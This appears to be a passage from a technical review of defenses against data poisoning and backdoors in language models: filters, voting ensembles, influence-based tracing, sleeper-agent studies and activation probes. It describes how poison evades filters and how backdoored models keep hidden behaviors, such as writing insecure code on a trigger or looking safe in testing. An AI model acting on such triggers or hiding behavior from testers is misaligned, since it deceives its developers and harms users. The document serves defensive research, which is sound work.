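| Common features are enough for good predictions | Votes among models trained on separate parts of the data | The task depends on rare features |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, let g(k) be the average output of models on inputs with a feature, when exactly k of the training examples have that feature. The strength at k is

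s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength at k is the effect of adding one more training example with that feature when k examples already have it. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples, with k set to a fixed fraction of that number. The justification is that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defense would have no reason to flag the trigger first. To illustrate how strength is measured, the researchers added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Networks trained on more of the marked images gave the planted answer more strongly on such images, while their output on clean images did not change.

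This assumption ties detection to the success of the attack, which makes detection hard to evade. But the assumption suits a small image dataset better than a web corpus. The web is full of rare phrases that almost completely determine the text after them, such as the opening line of a software license, and a trigger would have to be stronger than all of these to stand out. Strength also depends on k. For the gibberish backdoor, an extra document has a large effect somewhere between 100 and 250 documents and probably very little at 20 or 500, so the trigger looks weak if the developer measures at the wrong k.

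### Filters for text

Many text filters remove examples with high perplexity, on the assumption that poison reads badly. This would probably catch documents with long stretches of gibberish, but a language model can write fluent poison, and the filter then removes the wrong examples. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than clean ones in all three tasks. A filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one task and none of the poison with a more natural trigger. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports the same problem in text that agents retrieve from the web, where posts with planted text were more fluent than ordinary posts.

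A related filter removes examples on which a partly trained model still has a high loss. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested it after two passes through the poisoned data. It measured the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 if loss did not distinguish the two groups. The probability was 0.029 in one task and 0.000 in the other two. Poisoned examples therefore almost always had a lower loss than clean ones, the opposite of what the filter assumes, because the model had already learned them better. Removing examples with unusually low loss would have worked here, but in a larger dataset it would also remove clean examples that are easy to learn.

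Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning example by its gradient instead. They take the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and compute its 16 largest singular values. These measure how much of the gradient lies in each of 16 directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives fractions p₁ to p₁₆, and the score is the normalized entropy

−(1/ln 16) × Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

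The score is 0 if the gradient lies in a single direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. The method flags examples with high scores and automatically sets the cutoff at the gap between low and high scores. Unlike clustering, it can score each example on its own, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the data is poisoned.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, at a poison share of 10%. It caught all the poison in every case, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. They say poisoned examples score high because each one trains the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. The length of the answers may also play a part. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per answer token, and each term lies in a single direction, so the gradient of a longer answer can spread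 over more directions. The attacks all appended the same sentence to answers that are usually very short. If length explains much of the result, the filter would do worse on ordinary documents, which are all long.

The published scores imply that the filter also flagged about 8 to 10% of the clean examples in the WebQA dataset. Even when there was no attack, *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, removed 5 to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of sources. So a developer can't conclude that data was poisoned just because such a filter removed some of it.

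The table compares measured results. For WebQA, it includes two older filters that Zhao and colleagues tested: CUBE, which clusters a model's activations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. The shares of clean data are estimates from the published scores, except in the last row.

| Filter | Data and poison share | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | CIFAR-10 images, 250 or 500 added to a class of 5,000 | 77 to 100% | 2.5 to 5% |
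| GradSentry | WebQA, 10% | 100% | about 8 to 10% |
| CUBE | WebQA, 10% | 100% | about 20 to 23% |
| GraCeFul | WebQA, 10% | about 89% | almost none |
| High perplexity | Benchmark questions, equal numbers of poisoned and clean | 0 to 2.8% | at most 5% |

GraCeFul let about a tenth of the poison through on WebQA, and the attack success rate still fell to 0%.

### How much a filter has to catch

A filter's recall is the fraction of the poison that it catches. If an attacker gets N documents into the corpus and the backdoor needs T of them, the filter has to leave fewer than T. Its recall therefore has to exceed

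1 − T/N

Since 100 poisoned documents failed to create the gibberish backdoor, a filter can safely leave 100 in the training data for that attack. The recall it needs depends on how many the attacker inserts.

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. That follows only if the attacker plants far more poison than necessary, since an attack that uses the bare minimum fails if the filter catches a modest fraction of it. In their tests of the rare-string trigger at 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 20.0% in one run and 0.8% in another with a tenth as much poison. A filter with 90% recall might therefore have stopped most of that attack, although these were single runs, and an agent that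 runs a malicious command on even 0.8% of prompts is dangerous.

A filter with recall r forces the attacker to plant 1/(1 − r) times as many documents to get the same number through, or ten times as many at 90% recall and a hundred times at 99%. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, getting 10,000 pages into the corpus would take about 7.7 million attempts. That is a lot of spam, but an automated operation could perhaps manage it.

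This calculation treats the filter's misses as independent, which they usually aren't. If a filter misses one document because it reads like an ordinary technical note, it will probably miss others written in that style. If the filter is public, an attacker can also test documents against it and post only those that pass. A recall of 99% on last year's poisoned documents is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter will catch the next attack.

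False positives do little harm if the developer simply deletes every flagged document. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of 260 million documents flags 260,000 clean ones alongside at most 250 poisoned ones. Deleting them all removes a thousandth of the corpus, far less than ordinary quality filters discard. False positives are a bigger problem if someone has to check the flagged documents, for example to find out whether an attack took place. Checking 260,000 documents at one minute each would take one person about two working years. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, checking the documents flagged at the same rate would take about fifty.

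### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents another defense, which doesn't require recognizing poisoned examples. It divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each example to a part using a number computed from the example's content, so adding other examples can't change its assignment.

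Each example that an attacker inserts goes into one part and can affect only one classifier. In the worst case, it moves one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change unless the attacker inserts or deletes more than about

(n₁ − n₂)/2

examples. This is a guarantee, and it holds for any poison, including poison that the attacker designed with full knowledge of the hash function. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

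The guarantee is stated as a number of poisoned examples, which suits attacks that need a constant number of documents. But the gap in votes between the answers can't exceed the number of models, so the guarantee can't cover more than half that many examples. Covering 250 documents therefore takes at least about 500 models, even if they all agree. If 260 billion tokens of training text were split among 500 models, each would get about 0.5 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on all the text.

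On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's 1,200 classifiers reached a combined accuracy of 95.9%, and for half of the test images the guarantee covered at least 448 inserted or deleted examples. CIFAR-10 is harder, and each classifier needs more data. With 50 classifiers, accuracy was 70.2% and the guarantee for half of the images covered nine examples. With 250 classifiers, each had less data, and accuracy dropped to 55.7%. The guarantee dropped to five examples because the weaker classifiers disagreed more often. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by training several classifiers on each example.

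*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among separately trained models is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, as long as each model learns from as little data as possible.

This defense also gets stronger as corpora grow, unlike the spectral test, because it depends on the ratio N/n. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 500 models would give each almost 12 billion, enough for about 590 million parameters. That is still far below what developers want from a language model. If a true fact appears in only 250 documents, at most 250 of the 500 models can learn it from them, so a vote that shuts out 250 poisoned documents can also shut out the fact. Language models would also have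 to vote on one token at a time, because two of them rarely write the same paragraph, whereas classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, that a single poisoned document can corrupt a whole model, but the gibberish backdoor needs more than 100. If a developer randomly split a corpus containing 250 poisoned documents among five models, each would get about 50, and probably none would learn the backdoor. Splitting the data among k models reduces the poison in each as much as a filter with a recall of 1 − 1/k would, and nobody has to identify the poisoned documents. This is an extrapolation and offers no guarantee, since an attacker could plant five times as many poisoned documents.

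When the attacker can poison only one stage, the developer can split just that stage's data. Levine and Feizi studied this approach for attackers who change labels but not images. All their classifiers use the whole dataset to learn how to represent images, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the method tolerated 392 changed labels for half of the test images, and its accuracy was 89%. A developer who trusts a pretrained model could similarly fine-tune many copies of it on separate parts of the fine-tuning data. But splitting the 24,500 examples in Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning set among 500 copies would leave only 49 for each.

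### Screening a pretraining corpus

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, but they filter for quality, not for attacks. Graf and colleagues found that 28.8% of pages with comments passed the rules on format and length, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages that remained passed the quality filter. An attacker would therefore have to post about 18 times as much to get the same amount of poisoned text through, but the filters remove pages with natural comments almost as often as they remove poisoned ones.

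Removing duplicate documents made no difference because Graf and colleagues' pipeline compared whole documents, and two web pages with the same comment pasted onto them are still different documents. A filter that compares shorter passages might catch repeated comments, but an attacker can have a language model reword each one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so they would also be hard to find by looking for copies.

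Quality classifiers catch crude poison, such as Bouaziz and colleagues' jumbled documents, which weren't designed to avoid detection. But Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, with no chat format for a filter to detect. Graf and colleagues' results are less discouraging. When they removed the labels that made their planted comments look like a conversation, the comments still affected pretrained models almost as strongly, but had almost no effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning.

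Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and this can remove poison by accident. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from two attacks that depend on odd strings, one that produces gibberish and one that makes a model repeat its instructions. About two thirds of planted false claims survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning. Hu and colleagues' documents also state their rule as a fact, so rewriting might well preserve it, but this is untested.

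The alternative is to judge documents by where they come from. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing snapshots of a page over time and treating newly added user text as suspicious. These measures don't depend on how the poison reads, so an attacker couldn't defeat them by writing it better. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. The publishing platform WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could restrict commenting on many of them at once. Graf and colleagues have not measured how much poison any of these steps would stop. An attacker could also still buy an expired domain and control the whole page.

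Provenance records also help after an attack is discovered. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to verify which data went into a training run by checking randomly chosen parts of the computation. Unlike most earlier methods, it can also provide evidence that a given document was not used. A developer could then show customers that a model never trained on a poisoned source, but only after someone has identified that source.

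## Tracing a backdoor to the examples that caused it

The filters in the previous section search for poison before anyone knows what it does. A developer who has seen a model misbehave can instead work backward from the bad output. The developer estimates how much each training example influenced that output, removes the highest-ranked examples, retrains the model and tests it again. If the bad output comes back, the developer repeats these steps on the remaining data. Instead of retraining, some developers may prefer unlearning, which means adjusting the finished model to behave as if it had never trained on the removed examples.

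Tracing requires that someone has already seen the bad output, which for a backdoor means someone has come across the trigger. It also requires influence to be sparse enough for the list of suspects to be short. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents a defense for models that summarize text, argues that poisoned examples need disproportionate influence to change a model's behavior. Even so, the defense keeps the top 20% of training examples as suspects and needs a second filter to narrow them down. In a corpus of 260 million documents, the first step would leave 52 million suspects.

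### Poison that the model has learned too well

Influence estimates often rank poison too low because they depend on the size of an example's gradient, which shrinks once the model has learned the example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* with a case that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labeled "airplane." These networks always labeled new zeros "airplane," while networks trained without the 150 images did little better than guess, so those images clearly caused the behavior.

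Hammoudeh and Lowd scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, and a random order would score about 0.015 here. Influence functions scored 0.029. TracInCP, which compares the gradients of the training example and the bad output at several checkpoints saved during training, scored 0.309. The training loss was usually several orders of magnitude lower on the zeros than on the photographs, so the zeros had tiny gradients.

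The correction, called renormalization, divides every gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. With this change, TracInCP's score for training example i is proportional to

Σ ηₜ × cos(gᵢₜ, gₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t, gᵢₜ is the example's gradient and gₜ is the gradient of the bad output. Suppose a poisoned example's gradient has length 0.001 and points in exactly the same direction as the bad output's, while a clean example's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.01. Without the correction, the clean example scores ten times higher. With it, the poisoned example scores a hundred times higher. On the frogs and airplanes, the corrected score reached 0.977.

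Hammoudeh and Lowd then ran the full cycle of ranking, removal and retraining against four published attacks. Two were backdoors, and the other two had no trigger and each targeted a single test input.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | about 1% of 3,000 | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text, single target | 50 added to 67,349 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
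| Image, single target | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The attack always failed afterward on the starting input because the cycle stops only when that happens, so other triggered inputs are a better test. On those, the speech backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

The same scores can also help a developer find the bad output. An attacked input has an unusual number of very influential training examples, so the developer can rank a collection of inputs by how many each one has. For both backdoors and the text attack, this ranking separated the attacked inputs from the rest almost perfectly. However, the collection has to contain a triggered input, and the developer has to score the training data against every input in it.

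Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to fail when poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because the poisoned examples are then too common to be outliers. It would also fail if an attacker could make poison no more influential than clean data. When they optimized an image attack to do this, the area under the curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

### Influence that collapses

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one misclassified image and computes every training example's influence on it. It then blurs, rotates or recolors the image, pairs it with a random label, and computes the influences again. The poisoned examples lose influence every time, because they supported one particular link between trigger and label. Clean examples show no clear trend. The method flags a training example as poisoned if its influence drops sharply under nearly all of the alterations.

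The main tests used image classifiers and 50,000 training images, of which 125 to 500 were poisoned. After retraining without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% for all three attacks on both datasets. With plain influence functions, it was below 5% in three of the six cases.

However, only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. In one case, the method found all 125 poisoned images but also flagged about 4,200 clean ones. These false alarms affect the choice of unlearning method. Retraining from scratch and a forgetting-based method that takes less compute both tolerated them. Methods that push the model away from the flagged examples, or delete the weights associated with them, removed the poison but reduced accuracy much more.

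How much of the poison the developer has to find depends on the attack. For a trigger spread invisibly over the whole image, the developer had to find nearly all of it. For Witches' Brew, an attack that leaves the labels correct, the method found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images, yet removing everything it flagged ended the attack. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully successful. Li and colleagues conclude that a few images caused nearly all of the attack's effect. However, the comparison is uneven because the flagged set also included some 2,800 clean images (the method's precision was 3.3%), while the other set had none.

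### Searching by concept

Measuring influence on a single output tends to favor training examples with similar wording. Concept Influence, from Kowal and colleagues, avoids this by measuring influence on a direction inside the model. In fine-tuning tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, removing the examples it ranked highest reduced an "evil" trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20% sometimes made the model far worse than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, while training on only the top-ranked examples produced a score about ten times higher.

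They also tested shortcuts that avoid gradients. The fastest measures only how strongly each example activates the direction. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full method. On the same hardware, 260 million documents would take about six months with the shortcut and almost ten years with the full method, though a developer could divide the work among many machines. The shortcut sometimes failed when the training topic had little to do with the trait, as with wrong answers to math problems.

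These tests had no trigger, and the developer had to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues also report finding a backdoor's training data without knowing the trigger or the planted behavior. They compared a model's internal features before and after poisoning, on both clean and poisoned data, and kept the features that appeared only when the poisoned model processed poisoned data. Ranking training examples by their influence on these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946.

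That result comes from a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Half of its fine-tuning data was poisoned, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Suppose a cutoff catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean data. If half of the data is poisoned, 95% of the flagged examples are poison, but if one document in a million is poisoned, only about one in 55,000 flagged documents is. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, which a developer has for fine-tuning but not for pretraining from scratch.

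### Finding k examples among N

Removing one example at a time reveals little when the poison is redundant. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, saw this in a poisoned image dataset, where removing up to half of the training data at random did not affect the planted mistake. They instead average each example's effect over random subsets of the data, as described earlier, and use subsets of many sizes. For an example z, this average marginal effect is

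E[ U(S + z) − U(S) ]

Here S is a random subset that excludes z, and U(S) is how strongly a model trained on S shows the behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lin and colleagues train models on random subsets of the N examples and fit a regression that predicts the behavior from which examples were present. Each model provides information about all N examples at once, because every example is either in its subset or not. With fewer models than examples, infinitely many solutions fit, so they use the lasso, a regression that penalizes the sum of the effects' absolute values and therefore favors solutions in which most effects are zero. Engineers call this kind of problem sparse recovery.

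If only k of N training examples cause a behavior, the number of models needed to find them grows as k log N rather than N. Suppose one example among a million is responsible. Training a model on a random half of the data and checking for the behavior rules out about half of the candidates. Twenty models narrow a million candidates to about one, since 2^20 is roughly a million. With k responsible examples, it takes on the order of k times as many models.

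In their experiments, Lin and colleagues used 8 to 48 times k log₂ N models. With 20 poisoned images (k) among 49,970 (N), a factor of 8 meant about 2,500 models. The method found 58.8% of the poisoned images, and 95.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

For Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, k is 250 and N is about 260 million, assuming 1,000 tokens per document, so log₂ N is about 28 and k log₂ N is about 7,000. If the average subset is half of the corpus, training 7,000 models of the original size takes 3,500 times the original computation. The factors of 8 to 48 raise the number of models to between 56,000 and 335,000. Fine-tuning the original model on each subset, as Lin and colleagues did in their largest experiments, would take less computation than training each model from scratch.

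Redundancy raises the number further. The error bound that Lin and colleagues prove, for all the effects taken together, is proportional to

√(k log N / M)

where M is the number of models. Since the behavior can only go from 0 to 1, 250 interchangeable documents have to share one unit of credit, or about 0.004 each. The square root of the sum of their squared effects is then 1/√k, or 0.063. To bring the error below that, M has to grow as k² log N, which is about 1.7 million here before any constant factors.

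The approach is impractical when k is large. If a behavior depends on 1% of the corpus, or 2.6 million documents, even k log₂ N comes to 73 million models. The lasso can also mislead in that case. Because it sets many coefficients to zero, it can return a short list of documents when no small set is responsible.

### Replacing the retrained models

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse recovery without retraining the model. It assigns each training example to several random subsets and trains a steering operator for each subset. The operator is a small matrix that shifts the frozen model's output toward what training on that subset would produce. *STRIDE* then measures how much each operator changes the loss on the output under investigation, and uses the lasso to find the training examples that best explain those changes.

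Their largest test used a model with 1.38 billion parameters, 11.4 million training examples and 1,000 subsets. By their formula, k ln(N/k), tracing a backdoor to 250 documents among 260 million would take about 3,500 subsets, which is now feasible. Low accuracy is the greater obstacle. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of changing the training data was 0.167, compared with 0.114 for LoGRA, a gradient method.

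Dagli and colleagues also say that influence is sparse, but their evidence differs between pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the lasso typically selected about 55 examples per output, though its penalty encourages short lists. In fine-tuning, it typically gave some influence to 32,873 of the 100,000 examples in the dataset. By the same formula, recovering that many would take about 37,000 subsets, but the experiment used 100.

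The STRIDE experiments did not include a backdoor. In the closest one, benchmark math problems were planted in the fine-tuning data of a 500-million-parameter model, with each problem copied 100 times. A search succeeded if the leaked problem's score was among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. STRIDE found 32.6% of the leaks, LoGRA found 62.1%, and the two together found 74.2%. Some of STRIDE's successes were problems among the lowest scores, to which it had assigned no influence. A text-similarity model found 91.9%, so if the poison contains the trigger or the planted output word for word, searching the corpus for that text is likely to work better than estimating influence. Attribution is more useful when the poison doesn't resemble the output, as with the number lists that taught a model to answer in German.

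### What redundancy does to a ranking

Redundancy makes each poisoned example's influence small, but ranking examples depends only on their relative influence. In the earlier regression with 500 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, a poisoned example has about 400 times as much influence on the trigger weight as a clean one, so an exact calculation would rank all the poisoned examples first. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the ratio drops to four, and small errors in the estimates could rank some clean examples above poisoned ones.

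Removing poison in rounds should help. If the first round removes 400 of the 500 poisoned examples, the influence of each remaining one rises about thirteenfold. Hammoudeh and Lowd recompute the scores after every round, which requires another training run each time. The rounds stop once the observed output is fixed, which may leave almost enough poison for the backdoor to work. A few more poisoned documents in the next version of the corpus could then restore the backdoor.

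A set of examples can also matter even when its members' individual scores are unremarkable. In one *TraceGuard* test, removing the examples chosen by the paper's filter suppressed an attack much more than removing the same number at random. The filter's features did not need to match a ranking by individual influence to identify this set.

For diffuse behaviors, even removing many top-ranked examples may do little. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports that removing between 1% and 50% of the training data, starting with the examples that most influenced toxic text, did not effectively reduce toxicity in a 160-million-parameter model retrained from scratch. The experiment doesn't show whether toxicity depends on a very large part of the data or the influence scores were poor.

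### How far the tests reach

The strongest results on planted poison come from small models or from data with a high poison share.

| Method | Model tested | Poison in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalized influence | Text classifier, 125 million parameters | 50 examples, 0.07% | 99.6% of poison removed |
| Δ-Influence | Image classifier | 125 to 500 images, 0.25 to 1% | Attack success below 5% after retraining |
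| Concept Influence | Story writer, 33 million parameters | 50% | Area under the curve 0.946 |
| Average marginal effect | Image classifier | 20 images, 0.04% | 58.8% of poison found |
| STRIDE | Language models up to 1.38 billion parameters | No backdoor test | Correlation of 0.167 with measured effects |

Tracing has given mixed results on fine-tuned language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a backdoor planted in three models by poisoning 250 of 5,000 examples, or 5%. Given a triggered prompt, methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly at finding the poisoned examples, which closely resembled the clean ones. The paper's own method uses gradients of the model's internal representations and found them almost perfectly. The gibberish experiment used the same number of poisoned examples, but they made up one in a million of the training examples rather than one in 20.

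None of these tests traced a backdoor planted in a language model's pretraining. The computation would be large but possible. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much work as training on the corpus once, so a method that uses ten checkpoints would take roughly as much computation as ten training runs. False alarms are a harder problem. If a method wrongly flagged 8% of clean documents, as Δ-Influence did in the case with 4,200 false alarms, it would flag about 21 million in a corpus of 260 million.

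### Attribution after an incident

Attribution can't replace screening because it needs a bad output to start from. After an attack is discovered, that output is available, and even an incomplete list of suspect examples can be useful. Li and colleagues call this "poisoning forensics." The developer may be able to trace a single poisoned document to the website, account or contractor it came from, then remove everything from that source. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that knowing the target helps investigators work out what the attacker wanted and perhaps who the attacker was.

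Investigators can also test sources instead of documents, which makes both k and N smaller. Lin and colleagues grouped 1.2 million images by web address into 5,025 sources, five of them poisoned. Using about 740 models, they found 78% of the poisoned sources and flagged no clean ones. If 250 poisoned documents came from three of ten million web domains, k log₂ N would be about 70 instead of 7,000. An attacker who spreads comments over thousands of sites would remove this advantage.

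Repairing the model may not require attribution. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model not to respond to it, and 2,000 counterexamples almost eliminated Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. Tracing the poisoned documents matters more for the next model, which will learn the same backdoor if the developer trains it on them.

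## Sleeper agents and the search for backdoors inside a trained model

If poison gets past the filters, or if someone else trained the model, the developer has to deal with a backdoor in a finished model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove one. Anthropic describes the two planted behaviors in a later post. One group of models answered every request with the same hostile sentence if the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in public use. The other group wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with deliberate security holes when it stated the next. The training data also included ordinary examples that taught the models to be helpful and harmless when the trigger was absent.

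The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three and persisted most in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training taught some models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in testing while the hidden behavior remained.

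Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors with full control of the training and as much data as they needed. Their study therefore tests whether a well-learned backdoor survives, not how few examples an outside attacker would need to plant one.

### Why safety training can miss a backdoor

The earlier regression shows the basic problem. With 250 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, it gave a trigger weight v of 0.83. Suppose the developer continues training that model on clean examples alone. With t equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, the loss on an example whose target is 0 is

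(3w + vt)²

Its derivative with respect to v is 2t(3w + vt), which is zero whenever t is zero, so clean examples never change the trigger weight, however many the developer uses. Many training recipes also shrink every weight at each step, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight loses a millionth of its value per step and takes about 690,000 steps to halve.

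A neural network has no single parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean training does disturb a backdoor somewhat. To a first approximation, one training step on a clean example z changes the model's output f on a triggered prompt by

−η ∇f(θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

where η is the learning rate. This is small if the model already answers z well, because the gradient of the loss is then small. It is also small if the two gradients are nearly at right angles, as they would be if the model processes triggered and ordinary prompts in different ways.

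Clean training is more likely to remove a backdoor if the examples resemble triggered prompts and their answers contradict the planted behavior. The clean data that weakened or removed backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments included such examples, namely English answers to German questions and refusals of harmful requests. Clarke and colleagues found that similar clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, but they were training their models on poisoned examples at the same time. Once training no longer includes poisoned examples, nothing in the data restores a trigger weight that has started to fall.

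A further limitation of reinforcement learning is that it can only penalize what the model produces. If a backdoored agent misbehaves on 0.3% of ordinary prompts, 10,000 training prompts yield about 30 bad answers to penalize. The model can avoid those penalties by behaving well when the trigger is absent, which is what the attacker wants.

Adversarial training can have the same effect. Suppose a trigger consists of two words, each of which adds 3 to an internal score, and the planted behavior appears when the score exceeds 2. Either word alone sets it off. If testers discover this and the developer penalizes the behavior, training can raise the cutoff to 4. The two words together still score 6 and trigger the behavior, though neither does so alone.

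### Evidence since the first study

Later experiments confirm that backdoors can survive further training, but not that they usually do. In the clearest case, Hu and colleagues' command-line agent kept a backdoor from its pretraining data through all of its agent training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted close versions of the two original behaviors in 45 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. This confirms how easily supervised fine-tuning installs them, but the paper studies how to detect backdoors rather than whether they survive further training.

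An attacker who controls the model can also prepare it so that its backdoor survives later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) proposes a method that refines a backdoored coding agent before a developer fine-tunes it and applies reinforcement learning. Someone who only plants documents on the web cannot do this, so a backdoor's survival in a model prepared this way is weaker evidence that backdoors from data poisoning would survive.

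Retraining part of a model on clean data may leave a backdoor intact. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) simulated an attacker who froze the first six layers of GPT-2-medium while planting a backdoor in the rest, then trained those six layers on clean data for up to eight passes. All 20 models kept their backdoors, with average success rates of 98 to 100%. But the clean training changed only layers that the poisoned training had not, so retraining the whole model might have been more effective at removing the backdoors.

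Methods designed to remove backdoors work better than standard safety training but have drawbacks. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested two defenses against planted biased opinions in over 1,000 evaluations. One fine-tunes the model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. The other compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a second, trusted model and replaces suspicious tokens. Both reduced the planted bias, but they either made the model noticeably less capable or required a lot of extra computation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts, also removes backdoors better than standard safety training. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger,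 because the disturbance can imitate the trigger's effect inside the model.

### Detecting the behavior in the activations

A developer who can't remove a backdoor might still detect when it is triggered. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) tested this on Hubinger and colleagues' models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input.

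To build the probe, the team took a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, followed it with "yes" in one text and "no" in another, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting the average activation for the safe answers from the average for the dangerous ones gives a direction d. For a new prompt with activation a, the probe's score is

a · d

A high probe score predicts that the model is about to show its planted behavior. The score is computed from the prompt, before the model writes anything, and the texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor an example of that behavior.

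The team measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A probe built from a single question, answered once with "yes" and once with "no," reached 99.3%. Other questions on similar themes also gave more than 99%, and the method worked across different base models and both planted behaviors. In the code-writing model, coding questions with the trigger scored high, while other questions with the same trigger did not. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the year mentioned in the prompt.

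A detector with an AUROC above 99% can still raise many false alarms. If the scores for prompts with and without the trigger follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% means their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A cutoff that catches 95% of triggered prompts would then also flag about 3.4% of the others. If 100 of a million requests contain the trigger, the developer gets 95 correct alarms and roughly 34,000 false ones.

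Control tests showed why such a crude method worked. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as expected. But on the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions about plain facts reached up to 98.7%. One of the largest differences between the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave. About 45% of the way through the layers, those activations varied most along the direction that separated misbehavior from normal behavior.

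The team suspected that the signal was so strong because of how they had planted the backdoors, and warned that a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it might not show such a signal. That matters less for data poisoning, where someone does plant the behavior. It is unclear whether a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining leave as clear a signal as a large fine-tuning set. The model must distinguish triggered prompts from others internally to respond to them differently, but that difference may not lie along a direction that the developer can find with general questions.

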